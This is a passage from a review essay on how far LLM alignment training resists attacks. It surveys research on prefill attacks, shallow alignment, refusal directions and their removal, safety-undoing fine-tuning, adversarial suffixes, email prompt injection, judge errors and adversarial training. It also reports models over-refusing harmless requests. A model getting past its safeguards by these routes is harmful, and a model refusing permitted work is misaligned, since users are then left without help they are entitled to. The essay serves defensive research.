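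Given their assumptions, all three papers show that a bad prompt exists or that a bad output stays possible, but they don't show developers how to find one.

### Attackers run out of money

Qi and colleagues observe that security researchers tend to dismiss a defence once a single adaptive attack gets past it. It is fair to ask why alignment training should have to meet such a strict standard, since real attackers have limited time, money and skill. If each try costs c and succeeds with probability p, an attacker who keeps trying will pay c/p on average for one success. At a cent a try and a success rate of one in a thousand, that is $10. If better training lowers the rate to one in a million, it is $10,000, and an attacker who values the answer at $500 will give up. Better training can therefore deter most of the people who would have broken the model, even though it remains breakable.

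Other fields routinely accept this kind of protection, so requiring a chatbot to withstand every possible input would hold it to a stricter standard than they use. Manufacturers rate safes by how many minutes they hold out against a burglar with tools. Cryptographers use ciphers that anyone could break by trying every key, because doing so would take too long. Even the top security level in IEC 62443 doesn't guarantee protection against every attacker. Kolb and colleagues point out that attack trees often record an attack's cost, effort and required skill alongside its probability.

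The reply is good, but it doesn't make the accident rate good evidence about attackers. The minimax formula stays the same, but the set A is limited to the inputs that an attacker can find and send within a given budget, much as Hendrycks and Dietterich limit the size of δ to b. A developer who relies on this reply must specify the budget and measure what attackers achieve within it, and ordinary conversations give no information about either.

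Training can make jailbreaks succeed less often. Su and colleagues argued that jailbreaks are unpreventable, but they also modified the objective used in RLHF, and their version did better than the ordinary one on two standard collections of harmful requests without reducing the model's general ability.

The reply is much weaker if attackers share prompts. If a thousand people want the same forbidden answer and one working prompt serves them all, the $10,000 comes to $10 each. The developer can raise that cost again by blocking prompts as they surface and closing accounts that make thousands of attempts. But for the worst harms, one success may be enough, and the most worrying attacker may have a very large budget.

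Much also depends on how fast the attacker's effort grows as training improves. If an attacker can only ask again, a thousandfold cut in p means a thousand times as many attempts on average. In the mathematical model of Wolf and colleagues, a thousandfold cut in α lengthens the necessary prompt by only 6.9/β sentences, which is less than one and a half when β is 5. They note that better-aligned models need longer prompts, so limiting prompt length could in theory serve as a guardrail. However, the attacker also has to find the right sentences, and Wolf and colleagues had a badly behaved copy of the model to write them.

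They also found that β was about five times larger in the RLHF model than in the same model before alignment training. To explain this, they conjecture that RLHF may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier for a prompt to single out. If so, further training could lower the accident rate while shortening the prompt an attacker needs.

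## What does alignment training change inside a model?

Wolf and colleagues could only guess at what RLHF does to a model, because their theorem treats the model as a mixture of two sources of text. Other researchers have studied the training objectives, output probabilities and internal activity of real models. Their findings help explain why models that behave well on ordinary requests can misbehave on unusual ones.

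### Competing objectives and uneven coverage

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why safety training fails against jailbreaks.

Developers train a model towards several objectives, which can conflict. Pretraining rewards text that continues naturally, instruction training rewards doing what the user asks, and safety training rewards refusing some requests. Suppose a bookshop trains its chatbot to follow formatting instructions exactly and never to reveal the ending of a detective novel. A customer asks for a one-sentence summary of every chapter. When the chatbot reaches the last chapter, it cannot obey both rules, and its training may never have taught it which takes priority. Some attackers create this kind of conflict on purpose to jailbreak a model.

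The other reason, which Wei and colleagues call mismatched generalisation, is that safety training covers a much narrower range of inputs than pretraining. Suppose all the bookshop's examples of declining to name the murderer are in English. The chatbot also learned Welsh in pretraining, so it can understand the same question in Welsh, but it may answer because none of the examples showed it declining a question in Welsh.

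Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. GPT-4 gave forbidden answers to 8 of 32 harmful requests when a prompt included instructions that discouraged refusal. It gave none when those instructions were reversed, so the conflict between following instructions and refusing mattered, not just the prompt's odd format. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play jailbreak, apparently because Anthropic had trained it on them, but other kinds still worked. It even refused a harmless request presented as role play, which suggests that it had learned to refuse partly because of the format rather than the harm.

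Larger models are not necessarily more secure. When requests were written in a certain text encoding, GPT-4 answered some that it refused in plain English. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not answer them because it could not read the encoding. Wei and colleagues expect similar failures as models gain abilities, unless developers extend safety training to cover those abilities. They also don't expect scale to remove competing objectives, because the conflict comes from what training rewards. In RLHF, for example, the penalty for moving far from the original model works against learning to refuse.

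These are good explanations, but the evidence for them is indirect. OpenAI and Anthropic had not published the training data, so outsiders could not check what the safety examples covered. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) revisited mismatched generalisation using combined attacks, based on the hypothesis that a model can resist several techniques individually but fail when they are combined.

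### The first few tokens

Open models allow a more direct test because researchers can compare a model before and after alignment training. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) did this for Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They call alignment "shallow" if it mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer.

They took 330 harmful requests and paired each with a harmful answer. At each position in the answer, they gave the aligned model and the base model the same preceding text and compared their probabilities for the next token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

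D = Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v)).

Here p(v) is the probability the aligned model gives to token v, q(v) is the base model's probability, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. D is zero if the two models agree exactly. With only two possible tokens, if training moved their probabilities from 2% and 98% to 98% and 2%, D would be about 3.7. In both model families, D was much larger over the first few tokens than later. Given the start of a harmful answer, the aligned model predicted the rest in much the same way as the base model.

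The aligned models' refusals also almost always began the same way. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the requests, and the aligned Gemma model began with "I am unable" on 96.7%. Qi and colleagues then tested the base models, which had no alignment training, by starting their answers with refusal openings. Without an opening, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. With the opening "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. Shorter openings reduced the rates less, but both rates were 17% or lower with all five openings tested.

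The base models could already continue a refusal once it had begun, presumably because people who begin by apologising and declining seldom go on to help. Alignment training can therefore take a shortcut by making the opening of a refusal likely and leaving the rest of the answer to habits the model learned in pretraining.

Ordinary training doesn't penalise the shortcut of suppressing only the first token of a harmful answer. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that token. If training reduces the first probability to 0, the product is 0 even if the second is still 1. The model is then perfectly safe by the usual measure, although it would finish any harmful answer that had been started.

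The usual training data contains almost no answers that start giving forbidden instructions and then break off to refuse. Human writers do not naturally write such answers. In RLHF, the reward model scores answers generated by the model being trained, and once nearly all of these open with a refusal, training hardly ever reaches the middle of a harmful answer.

When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful text in 42.1% of cases. With 40 tokens, it did so in 57.0%. They then trained the model further on 256 harmful requests, mixed with ordinary requests to preserve its usefulness. For half of the harmful training cases, the example answer began with up to 100 harmful tokens before changing to a refusal. After this training, the two rates fell to 2.8% and 4.5%, and the model's divergence from the base model stayed higher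 deep into the answer. Its win rate on a general test of helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

Deeper training also helped against an attacker who can change only the request. The success rate of an automated search for jailbreak text fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on one set of requests and from 65.6% to 19.0% on another. These reductions are useful but much smaller than those for supplied openings, so shallowness probably explains only part of why such jailbreaks work.

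### Why later tokens change less

The missing examples are one explanation for shallow alignment. Two papers from 2026 look for another in the training process itself.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* that early tokens receive a stronger training signal because they influence every token that follows, while late tokens affect little besides their own prediction. To look for signs of unfinished learning, they counted "base-favored tokens", to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the aligned model does. They found about 45 at early positions and 35 at later ones in harmful contexts, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words.

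These counts are hard to interpret. Probabilities sum to one, so training that makes some tokens more likely must make others less likely, and any change produces base-favored tokens. The analysis also compared a Llama 3.1 base model with an aligned Llama 3 model, so some of the difference may come from the change of version.

The paper's training experiment is better evidence that the later tokens matter. Bach and colleagues penalised tokens that the base model favoured in harmful contexts, then tested the models by supplying harmful openings. Attack success fell from 23.0% to 0.5% on Llama-2-7B, from 90.1% to 14.8% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 96.1% to 16.4% on Qwen-3-8B. On Qwen-2.5-7B it fell only from 85.9% to 44.3%, which suggests that unfinished learning is not the whole problem.

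*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai et al., 2026) offers a more mathematical account. Autoregressive consistency is a language model's tendency to continue whatever kind of answer is already under way. In its idealised form, after some position in an answer, the base model gives the actual next token a probability above 1 − ε, where ε can be as small as you like.

Training a model to refuse changes its predictions for the opening words of a refusal far more than for the rest. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct next token. Training changes p by adjusting a raw score for each token, and it raises the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.02, this factor is 0.98. If it gives the fortieth word a probability of 0.99, because a refusal is already well under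 way, the factor is 0.01. Lyu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the later predictions stay close to the base model's over many training steps. The proof covers both supervised fine-tuning and a common method of training directly on comparisons.

The theorem's assumptions are fairly strong. It limits how far training may move the weights in total, so it doesn't cover very long or aggressive training. It also assumes near-certainty about the next token, and real models fall well short of that. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions. Lyu and colleagues defend values of around 0.5 as already high for open-ended text, which is reasonable because a sentence can continue in many ways. But at 0.5 the push is still half its maximum, so the effect should be a good deal weaker than in the theorem.

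If models tend to continue whatever is under way, harmful text should be able to redirect an answer from the middle as well as from the start. Shallowness alone doesn't predict this. Lyu and colleagues tested the prediction by placing a short harmful passage partway through a refusal. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B both went on to produce harmful text more than 75% of the time. They then gave Llama-2-7B-Chat three kinds of further training and tested it with harmful passages of 25 to 100 tokens.

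| Further training | Harmful text at the start | Harmful text partway through a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75–84% | 77–86% |
| Refusals after a harmful opening, as in Qi and colleagues | 4–21% | 18–34% |
| Refusals after a harmful passage at any point | 7–21% | 3–6% |

Training on harmful openings also gave partial protection against harmful passages in the middle of an answer. Training on harmful passages at any point worked much better in the middle and about as well at the start, except on Gemma-2-9B, where it did somewhat worse at the start. It also cut the success rate of an automated prompt search, which was not part of the training, from 34.5% to 2.5%. Lyu and colleagues conclude that depth is an incomplete goal, and that a model should learn to recover wherever an answer goes wrong. Their results support this, but they also fit the older idea of mismatched generalisation,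 because each method did best, or nearly best, on the kind of failure in its training examples.

### A compact feature for refusal

Output probabilities show what a model is likely to write but not how the model computes them. Each layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token in the text. Researchers often treat such a list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and many concepts, including sentiment and humour, seem to correspond to directions in that space.

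*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) traced refusal to one direction in each of 13 open chat models, which ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters (weights). Suppressing this direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones, such as a request to list the benefits of yoga, which one model declined because it said yoga could be dangerous.

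Models seem to represent many things compactly, which is not a defect in itself. But a great deal of protection depended on one direction, which an attacker with access to the model's internals could disable. An attacker who can only enter text may also be able to weaken it, since Arditi and colleagues found that some jailbreak text interfered with the same direction.

In the same study, suppressing the refusal direction in Llama-2-7B produced forbidden answers to 79.9% of requests in one test without the developer's standing instructions, but only 22.6% with them. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. The instructions made little difference in Qwen models. Something besides the single direction was therefore contributing to refusal in the Llama models, although anyone running a model on their own machine can leave the standing instructions out.

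*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) found several directions that control refusal independently, although the effect weakened as the researchers searched for more. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of dangerous requests, questions too vague to answer and tasks beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction, and some pairs of directions were nearly at right angles. After the researchers removed a direction linked to safety, the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were vague or beyond their abilities.

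But strengthening any of the 11 directions made the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the choice of direction mainly affected the wording. Joad and colleagues attribute this to a core of features shared by all the kinds of refusal, with more specialised features around it. A weaker form of the original finding therefore still holds. Refusal has more than one part, but in these models a simple intervention can still increase or decrease much of it. Joad and colleagues also cite evidence that base models already refuse some requests and that fine-tuning amplifies existing mechanisms. This agrees with the finding that an apology is enough to make a base model decline.

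*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a more hopeful result. It found one direction inside models for whether a request is harmful and another for whether to refuse it. Strengthening the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless requests as harmful, while strengthening the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the internal judgement of harm. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises this work as suggesting that a model may still register a request as harmful while a jailbreak suppresses its refusal.

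*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signal of harm became clearer as a harmful answer grew longer, at least when read at the special markers that normally open the assistant's turn. So a model whose safe behaviour is shallow may still detect harm deep into an answer, and developers may be able to connect its behaviour more closely to that signal. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together across the request and the answer, and reports better safety without a loss of general ability.

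### Undoing the behaviour

Alignment training leaves most of what a model learned in pretraining in place, so later training may need to change very little to bring harmful answers back. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on a small set of harmful examples, the share of test requests it answered harmfully rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The largest changes were again in the first few tokens.

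Microsoft reported in February 2026 that a small amount of further training could remove the safety behaviour of 15 open language models. It added that alignment still meaningfully reduces harmful outputs in many real deployments. Both can be true because most users never retrain a model.

A model's internal judgement of harm seems harder to remove. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions barely changed this judgement. They used it to build a detector for unsafe requests that still worked after the fine-tuning. A company that hosts a model could run a similar detector as one of its safeguards.

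Using fine-tuning to remove the effects of alignment training is an option only for attackers who can retrain the model's weights. It does not directly help with a jailbreak or a prompt injection.

Customers of a fine-tuning service can make a model more harmful without meaning to. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%, although the new data was benign. Gemma barely changed, going from 1.8% to 2.0%. A developer would need to guard against such accidents as well as attacks.

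A developer that runs the fine-tuning service has some control over both cases. Qi and colleagues changed the training objective so that the probabilities of an answer's first five tokens could not easily change. After training on harmful examples, the attack success rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under the ordinary objective. After training on conversation summaries, it was 3.2%, with almost no loss in summary quality. This would not stop someone with their own copy of the weights, who can choose any objective.

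### Must good behaviour be shallow?

This work doesn't show that trained good behaviour has to be shallow. Qi and colleagues made it deeper with a few hundred examples, and changing the training schedule can also help. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested staged and standard forms of training on comparisons in three models. Staged training suppressed unsafe tokens about 2.7 times as strongly as standard training between positions 20 and 100 of an unsafe answer. Even Lyu and colleagues' theorem applies only to certain training objectives, used with traditional kinds of examples.

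*ShallowDefend* (2026) instead trains a model to assess a request and commit to a decision before it replies. The resulting model differs from the base model throughout its answer, but so does an unaligned model that follows the same procedure. Distance from a base model is therefore a poor measure of safety by itself. Overwriting the decision made replies safer or less safe, so the early part of the answer still had considerable influence, though the training gave the later part some resistance of its own.

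The other weaknesses may be harder to remove. A useful assistant has to follow instructions and also refuse some of them, so its objectives will sometimes conflict however deep the training goes. Developers can broaden safety training, but they would have to keep doing so as models learn to do more. Retraining can in principle undo even deep alignment, so the practical question is how much effort that takes.

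Most of the detailed measurements come from open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, many of them from 2023 and 2024. Arditi and colleagues studied models of up to 72 billion parameters, but Joad and colleagues make no claim about models of 70 billion or more, where extra circuitry might separate the kinds of refusal. Wei and colleagues tested the leading closed models of 2023, but only through their inputs and outputs.

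There is better evidence that large recent models are also vulnerable to supplied openings. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) found that all 50 open models it tested were vulnerable, including large reasoning models, and that larger models were not generally more resistant. Some reasoning models did resist generic openings better. These tests measured behaviour, so the results are consistent with shallow alignment but do not locate it inside the models.

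It is still unclear how deep the changes from alignment training go in the leading closed models. Their developers can stop users from supplying the opening of a response and can add filters, so outsiders may learn little about the underlying model from a failed attack. Measuring depth as Qi and colleagues did requires the token probabilities of both the aligned model and its base version, and normally only the developer of a closed model has both.

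## How much resistance does ordinary alignment training give?

Ordinary alignment training makes a model harder to attack, though often not by much. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) attacked one open model after each stage of its training. With ten tries per request, they succeeded on every request before alignment training and on 31% to 50% of requests after supervised fine-tuning, depending on the attack. Later training stages removed much of that protection.

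"Ordinary" here means that developers generated no attacks for the training, though they often add some known ones to their examples.

### Optimised strings

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues asked in a paper's title, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* Zou and colleagues published discouraging evidence the same year. They used an automated search to find strings of tokens, usually nonsense, that got aligned models to answer harmful requests. The search needs access to a model's weights, but some strings also worked on models that weren't used in the search, including GPT-3.5. Many researchers came to believe that an attacker could find such strings using open models and then use them on almost any other model.

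Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, tested this belief on 13 open models. Their results were similar to those of Zou and colleagues on the models both teams tested. But the strings had almost no effect on six models whose developers had trained them for safety with RLHF or directly on comparisons. The open models on which the strings worked had mostly been trained to imitate examples. GPT-3.5 was an exception, because the strings worked on it even though it was trained with RLHF.

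### Imitation and comparison

Meade and colleagues also ran the search directly on each model, which is a harder test. The search had up to 24 hours to find one string that would work on 25 harmful requests. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, one of the models trained on comparisons, three strings found this way raised the rate of harmful answers by only four percentage points on average. The search succeeded faster and more often on models that had learned to refuse purely by imitation.

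A model that does better on ordinary harmful requests can still be easier to attack. Meade and colleagues made one of the imitators by fine-tuning a base Llama 2 model on the answers of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Across five collections of plain harmful requests, it gave fewer harmful answers on average than Starling-7B-β, a model trained on comparisons. But after 100 steps of the search, the strings had raised the imitator's rate of harmful answers by at least 40 points and had not raised Starling's at all.

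It isn't clear that training on comparisons makes models more secure than training by imitation. Meade and colleagues also trained two copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same data, one by imitation and one directly on comparisons, using a common method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). The search broke both about equally fast and equally often. The researchers suspect that the model was too small, or the data too limited, for DPO to work properly. They may be right, but this was their only comparison in which only the training method differed. Several of the resistant models had also gone through extensive human red-teaming, so their resistance may come more from the examples they were trained on than from the method.

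Resistance to one attack is also weak evidence of resistance to others. *Break the Breakout* (2024) treats Starling-7B-α as a model without safety training and reports that it was highly vulnerable to jailbreaks. Yet the strings that Meade and colleagues transferred from other models barely affected it.

### One model after each stage

Comparing finished models from different companies makes it hard to separate the effects of training methods, data and base models. Ehghaghi and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by using Tulu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model whose developers released a version after each training stage. The stages were supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a sum.

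The study tested three kinds of attack on 200 harmful requests: an automated search with access to the model's weights, a second language model that rewrote each request after a refusal, and ready-made templates. The table gives the share of requests on which each attack succeeded within ten queries and, in brackets, the average number of arithmetic operations, in trillions, it needed to succeed on half the requests.

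| Stage | Search using the weights | Rewriting by another model | Ready-made templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100% (59) | 100% (11) | 100% (9) |
| After fine-tuning | 31% (not reached) | 42% (not reached) | 50% (52) |
| After DPO | 52% (521) | 75% (80) | 67% (41) |
| After RLVR | 54% (504) | 79% (72) | 90% (26) |

The finished model is harder to break than the base model by every measure, though only barely by the success rate of templates. Breaking it takes twenty-six trillion operations, nearly three times what the base model required. A modern graphics card can still perform that many in seconds, so an attacker would hardly notice the difference.

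The loss of resistance after fine-tuning is more surprising. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the DPO data contained few attacks, and that rewarding correct answers may teach a model to give less weight to refusing. Neither explanation has been tested. The published Tulu 3 recipe includes artificial jailbreak prompts in the fine-tuning stage, so that stage was not entirely ordinary training, which may be why it did best. The experiment covers one model family, and none of the attackers adapted to the model's defences.

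These results seem to contradict those of Meade and colleagues, whose most resistant models were trained on comparisons. Both can be right if resistance depends less on which method is used than on which answers the data favour. Training on comparisons could strengthen resistance when the data favour good refusals, and weaken it when they mostly favour helpful or well-written answers. The two small models fit this explanation, since they were trained on the same data and behaved the same way.

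### Training for other abilities

Training that has nothing to do with safety can do more damage than DPO did to Tulu 3. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, compared 32 open models from 13 families, using 56 jailbreak techniques and 4.6 million calls to the models. One of the clearest comparisons is between Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and a version that DeepSeek fine-tuned on worked reasoning from its own R1 model. Li and colleagues added text to harmful requests to encourage the models to start working on them. This succeeded on 7.9% of requests to the original model and 58.6% of requests to the fine-tuned version.

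The attack and the underlying model were the same in both tests, so the extra training very probably made the model less resistant. Li and colleagues think that reasoning examples also make a model better at following any instruction, which would help an attacker. However, the same kind of training made some other models more resistant to this attack.

The gaps between model families were large too. GPT-OSS, Qwen3-Next and Gemma 3 resisted best, while Seed-OSS, older Mistral models and the models trained on R1's reasoning did worst. An ordinary test can miss such weakness, as it did with Seed-OSS-36B, whose attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 96.5% when the attacker could supply the opening of the model's answer. Li and colleagues interpret the gaps as signs of how much each company invested in safety. That is plausible, but the companies' data and methods differ in too many ways for the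 comparison to show which part of the training helped.

Li and colleagues found no general relation between model size and security, and in most families the larger models were more vulnerable. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that, in the Qwen 2.5 family, the search attack needed 20 times as much computation to succeed on half the requests against the 7-billion-parameter model as against the smallest one. Most of that increase comes from running a bigger model, since the larger one has about 15 times as many parameters and each step of the search takes roughly that much more computation. The attack's success rate within ten queries did fall, from 99% to 73%, while the rate for templates fell only from 99% to 94%.

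### Training a character

Some developers try to give a model a character, such as a curious or caring one, hoping it will behave well in situations that no training example covers. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version of this method in *Open Character Training*. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 personas and trained three small models to answer as each persona would. They then trained the models on text in which the models described their own character or talked to themselves. The training involved no attacks, so it counts as ordinary alignment training.

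To test how deep the character went, researchers told the models to drop any role-play and answer naturally, then used a classifier to guess the persona from the answer. On average, trained personas survived better than those produced by written instructions or by steering the model's activations. In another test, the trained model had to continue a conversation that opened with a reply from the original model, in its neutral voice. The classifier scored between 0.86 and 0.95 on the next reply, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 for models that hadn't had the self-descriptive training.

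So ordinary training can make a manner of speaking hard to dislodge. This doesn't show that the model is secure, because the classifier didn't check whether the answers were harmful, and a model can keep a gentle persona while explaining something dangerous. The averages also include a persona that Maiya and colleagues trained to mislead and harm users, whose persistence is undesirable.

In *Latent Personality Alignment*, Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model's character helps it resist jailbreaks. They trained models to agree or disagree with 66 statements about personality traits such as conscientiousness and malice, without showing them any harmful requests. On Llama 3 8B, the success rate fell from 27% to zero for the automated search, and from 26% to 6% for an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request. On Llama 2 7B, the rates fell only slightly, from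 40% to 34% for the search and from 21% to 20% for the rewriting attack.

Le and colleagues also report 2.6 times better performance on "unseen attack distributions". These were collections of harmful requests, not new methods of attack. Llama 3 mishandled 6.9% of the requests before the training and 2.6% after it. They compared the trained model only with the original, so the result doesn't show that personality statements transfer better than examples of refusal would have.

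Although the examples were harmless, this was adversarial training rather than ordinary training. While the model learned its answers, an algorithm disturbed its internal activations to push it towards wrong ones, and the model had to answer correctly anyway. Crediting the character would call for a comparison run with the same statements and no disturbances, and Le and colleagues do not report one.

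The good traits in the statements may not be the main source of the resistance. When Le and colleagues reversed the statements, so that the model claimed bad traits, the rewriting attack succeeded more often than on the untreated model (38% against 26%), which suggests that the resistance came from the good traits. But a follow-up, *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026), found that reversed, shuffled or irrelevant statements could also bring the success rate of plain harmful requests on Qwen3-8B close to zero, though they greatly reduced the model's general ability. Relevant traits seem to make the training less damaging to that ability.

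Some of the resistance is also plain reluctance to answer. With the first version of the method, the refusal rate on a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous was 97.3%. In the follow-up it was 66%, compared with 53% for the untreated model. That is much better, but the method still causes more refusals for people with legitimate questions.

### Whose instructions count?

Good character helps least against prompt injection, because a well-meaning model can still misjudge who is entitled to ask it for something. A conscientious receptionist on her first day could make the same mistake. If a caller says he is the director's doctor and urgently needs the director's home number, she may give it to him because she wants to help.

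An assistant that reads email is in a similar position when a stranger's message tells it to forward the last three invoices. Refusal training may help if a planted instruction asks for something plainly destructive, but forwarding invoices would be a proper request if it came from the user.

If an assistant follows reasonable-looking instructions with probability p and can't tell whether they came from its user or from a document, it will also follow planted instructions with probability p. If more training raises p from 0.90 to 0.99, the assistant becomes more dependable for users, but the chance that it ignores a planted instruction falls from 10% to 1%. A secure assistant needs a high probability of following its user's instructions and a low probability of following anyone else's, but general helpfulness tends to raise both. Some versions of the personality training even taught models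 to agree with the statement "I believe that others have good intentions", which is risky for an assistant that reads email from strangers.

Greater ability could make a model more or less resistant to planted instructions. A more capable model may be better at recognizing that it shouldn't follow instructions found in an invoice, but it is also better at carrying out complicated ones, including some that a weaker model wouldn't understand. Jailbreak tests can't settle which effect is larger, because the request in a jailbreak comes from the user, so the model doesn't have to distinguish the user's instructions from planted ones. (Li and colleagues list "prompt injection" among their most effective techniques, but they use the term for certain jailbreaks that a user types.) The obvious way to teach the distinction is to train a model on documents that contain planted instructions and reward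 it for ignoring them, but this goes beyond ordinary alignment training because the developer has to generate attacks.

### Weak attacks flatter a defence

An attack can fail simply because it was poorly designed, so a measured success rate is at best a lower limit on what a better attacker could achieve. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is a bigger problem for language models than it was for image classifiers. Attacks with access to an undefended classifier's weights nearly always broke it, so when such an attack failed against a defended classifier, researchers could treat the failure as evidence that the defence worked. For some small classifiers, they could even prove an upper limit on the damage. Automated attacks on language models often have success rates well below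 100% even when the model has no defence, and when the paper was written, skilled people attacking by hand still did better.

In Merzouk and colleagues' tests of Mistral-7B after personality training, an automated search for attacks succeeded on 3% of harmful requests, while asking plainly, with no attack, succeeded on 33%. An attacker who can run the search can also just ask, so the 3% understates how vulnerable the model is. The search may have produced strings that confused the model or made it more likely to refuse. Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge that they did not build an attack specifically for their method.

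Budgets and definitions vary just as much.

| Study | Attacker's budget | Judge | What the success rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meade and colleagues | Up to 24 hours of search per string | Llama Guard | Harmful answers beyond those that plain requests produce |
| Ehghaghi and colleagues | Ten queries per request | Llama 3.1 8B | Requests with at least one harmful answer |
| Li and colleagues | Prepared prompts, the same for every model | Qwen3Guard, by majority of nine votes | Responses with a harmful answer or harmful reasoning |

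Meade and colleagues ran their search algorithm for about 1,730 steps on average, while Ehghaghi and colleagues ran the same algorithm for at most ten. The fine-tuned Tulu model's 31% was therefore measured against a very short search. The comparison is not exact, because the longer search had to find one string for 25 requests, while the shorter one could tailor its string to a single request.

The last column matters too, because the studies score harm differently. Meade and colleagues subtract the harmful answers that a model gives without any attack, so a model that goes from 60% to 90% gets the same score as one that goes from zero to 30%. Li and colleagues count a response as unsafe if the model's reasoning is harmful, even if it then refuses. Without an added reasoning attack, Qwen3-32B gave unsafe responses to 7.0% of one set of requests when it answered immediately and to 21.9% when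 it reasoned first. If only the final answers count, the second figure drops to 13.3%, so reasoning still made the model less safe on this test, but by much less.

Schwinn and colleagues add that a single score often mixes resistance to attack with differences in what developers wanted their models to do. For instance, some tests count reciting copyrighted text as a failure, but not every developer trains models to avoid it. A model without that training would score lower on "robustness" even if no one attacked it. They recommend narrower tests that each cover one kind of harm, run on open models so that other researchers can repeat them.

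### Judges make mistakes

People can't read millions of answers, so researchers have another model judge which are harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) compared such judgments with 6,642 human labels, covering five ways of prompting or attacking four open models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four widely used judge models did little better than chance.

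The sample was unusually hard, which makes this result less alarming. The human labellers saw only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, so the plain refusals that any judge would get right were mostly missing. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels on 730 answers and found less alarming results. On the 400 answers that included refusals, the best three judges agreed with people 88% to 92% of the time. One of the three was the HarmBench classifier, which had done badly on the harder sample.

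A judge can agree with human labels most of the time and still get the success rate badly wrong. Mu's other 330 answers contained no outright refusals, and people had labelled 73 of them as successful jailbreaks. A judge that marked every attack as a failure would have agreed with those labels 78% of the time. The JailbreakBench judge agreed 85.5% of the time, but more than a third of the answers it counted as successes were failures according to the human labels.

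Errors like these add up when an attacker gets many tries. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, and an attack produces 100 harmless answers to a request, researchers have about a 63% chance of recording a false success. One method in *A Coin Flip for Safety* makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of all the attacks according to the automatic judge, but the lowest after correcting for the share of flagged answers that people agreed were harmful.

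Comparing a model before and after training, with the same attack and the same judge, removes only some of these errors. A judge's accuracy also depends on which model wrote the answer, and alignment training changes how a model writes. The fall from 100% to 31% in the Tulu 3 experiment is probably too large for judge errors to explain, but they could explain the difference between 52% after DPO and 54% after RLVR.

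## Does adding attacks to the training close the gap?

Adversarial training makes language models considerably harder to attack, at least by methods similar to those used in training. How well it protects against other attacks varies widely between experiments.

### The training loop

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) used a simple version of the method on models that sort text into two categories, such as spam and legitimate email. In each round, they took 200 ordinary examples and searched for short strings of tokens that would make the current model misclassify them. They added the attacked examples to a pool, then trained the model to label 1,000 examples correctly, up to 800 from the pool and the rest unaltered. They made the search longer each round, because a search of fixed length soon found few strings that worked.

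The loop approximates the minimax problem, with the search in place of the maximisation and the training in place of the minimisation. In this experiment, the objective is roughly

min over θ of E[max L(θ, x + s)],

where x is an ordinary example and s is any string of ten tokens added to its end. The formula still contains an average, so the training aims to protect a typical email against its worst string, which is less than protecting the worst email.

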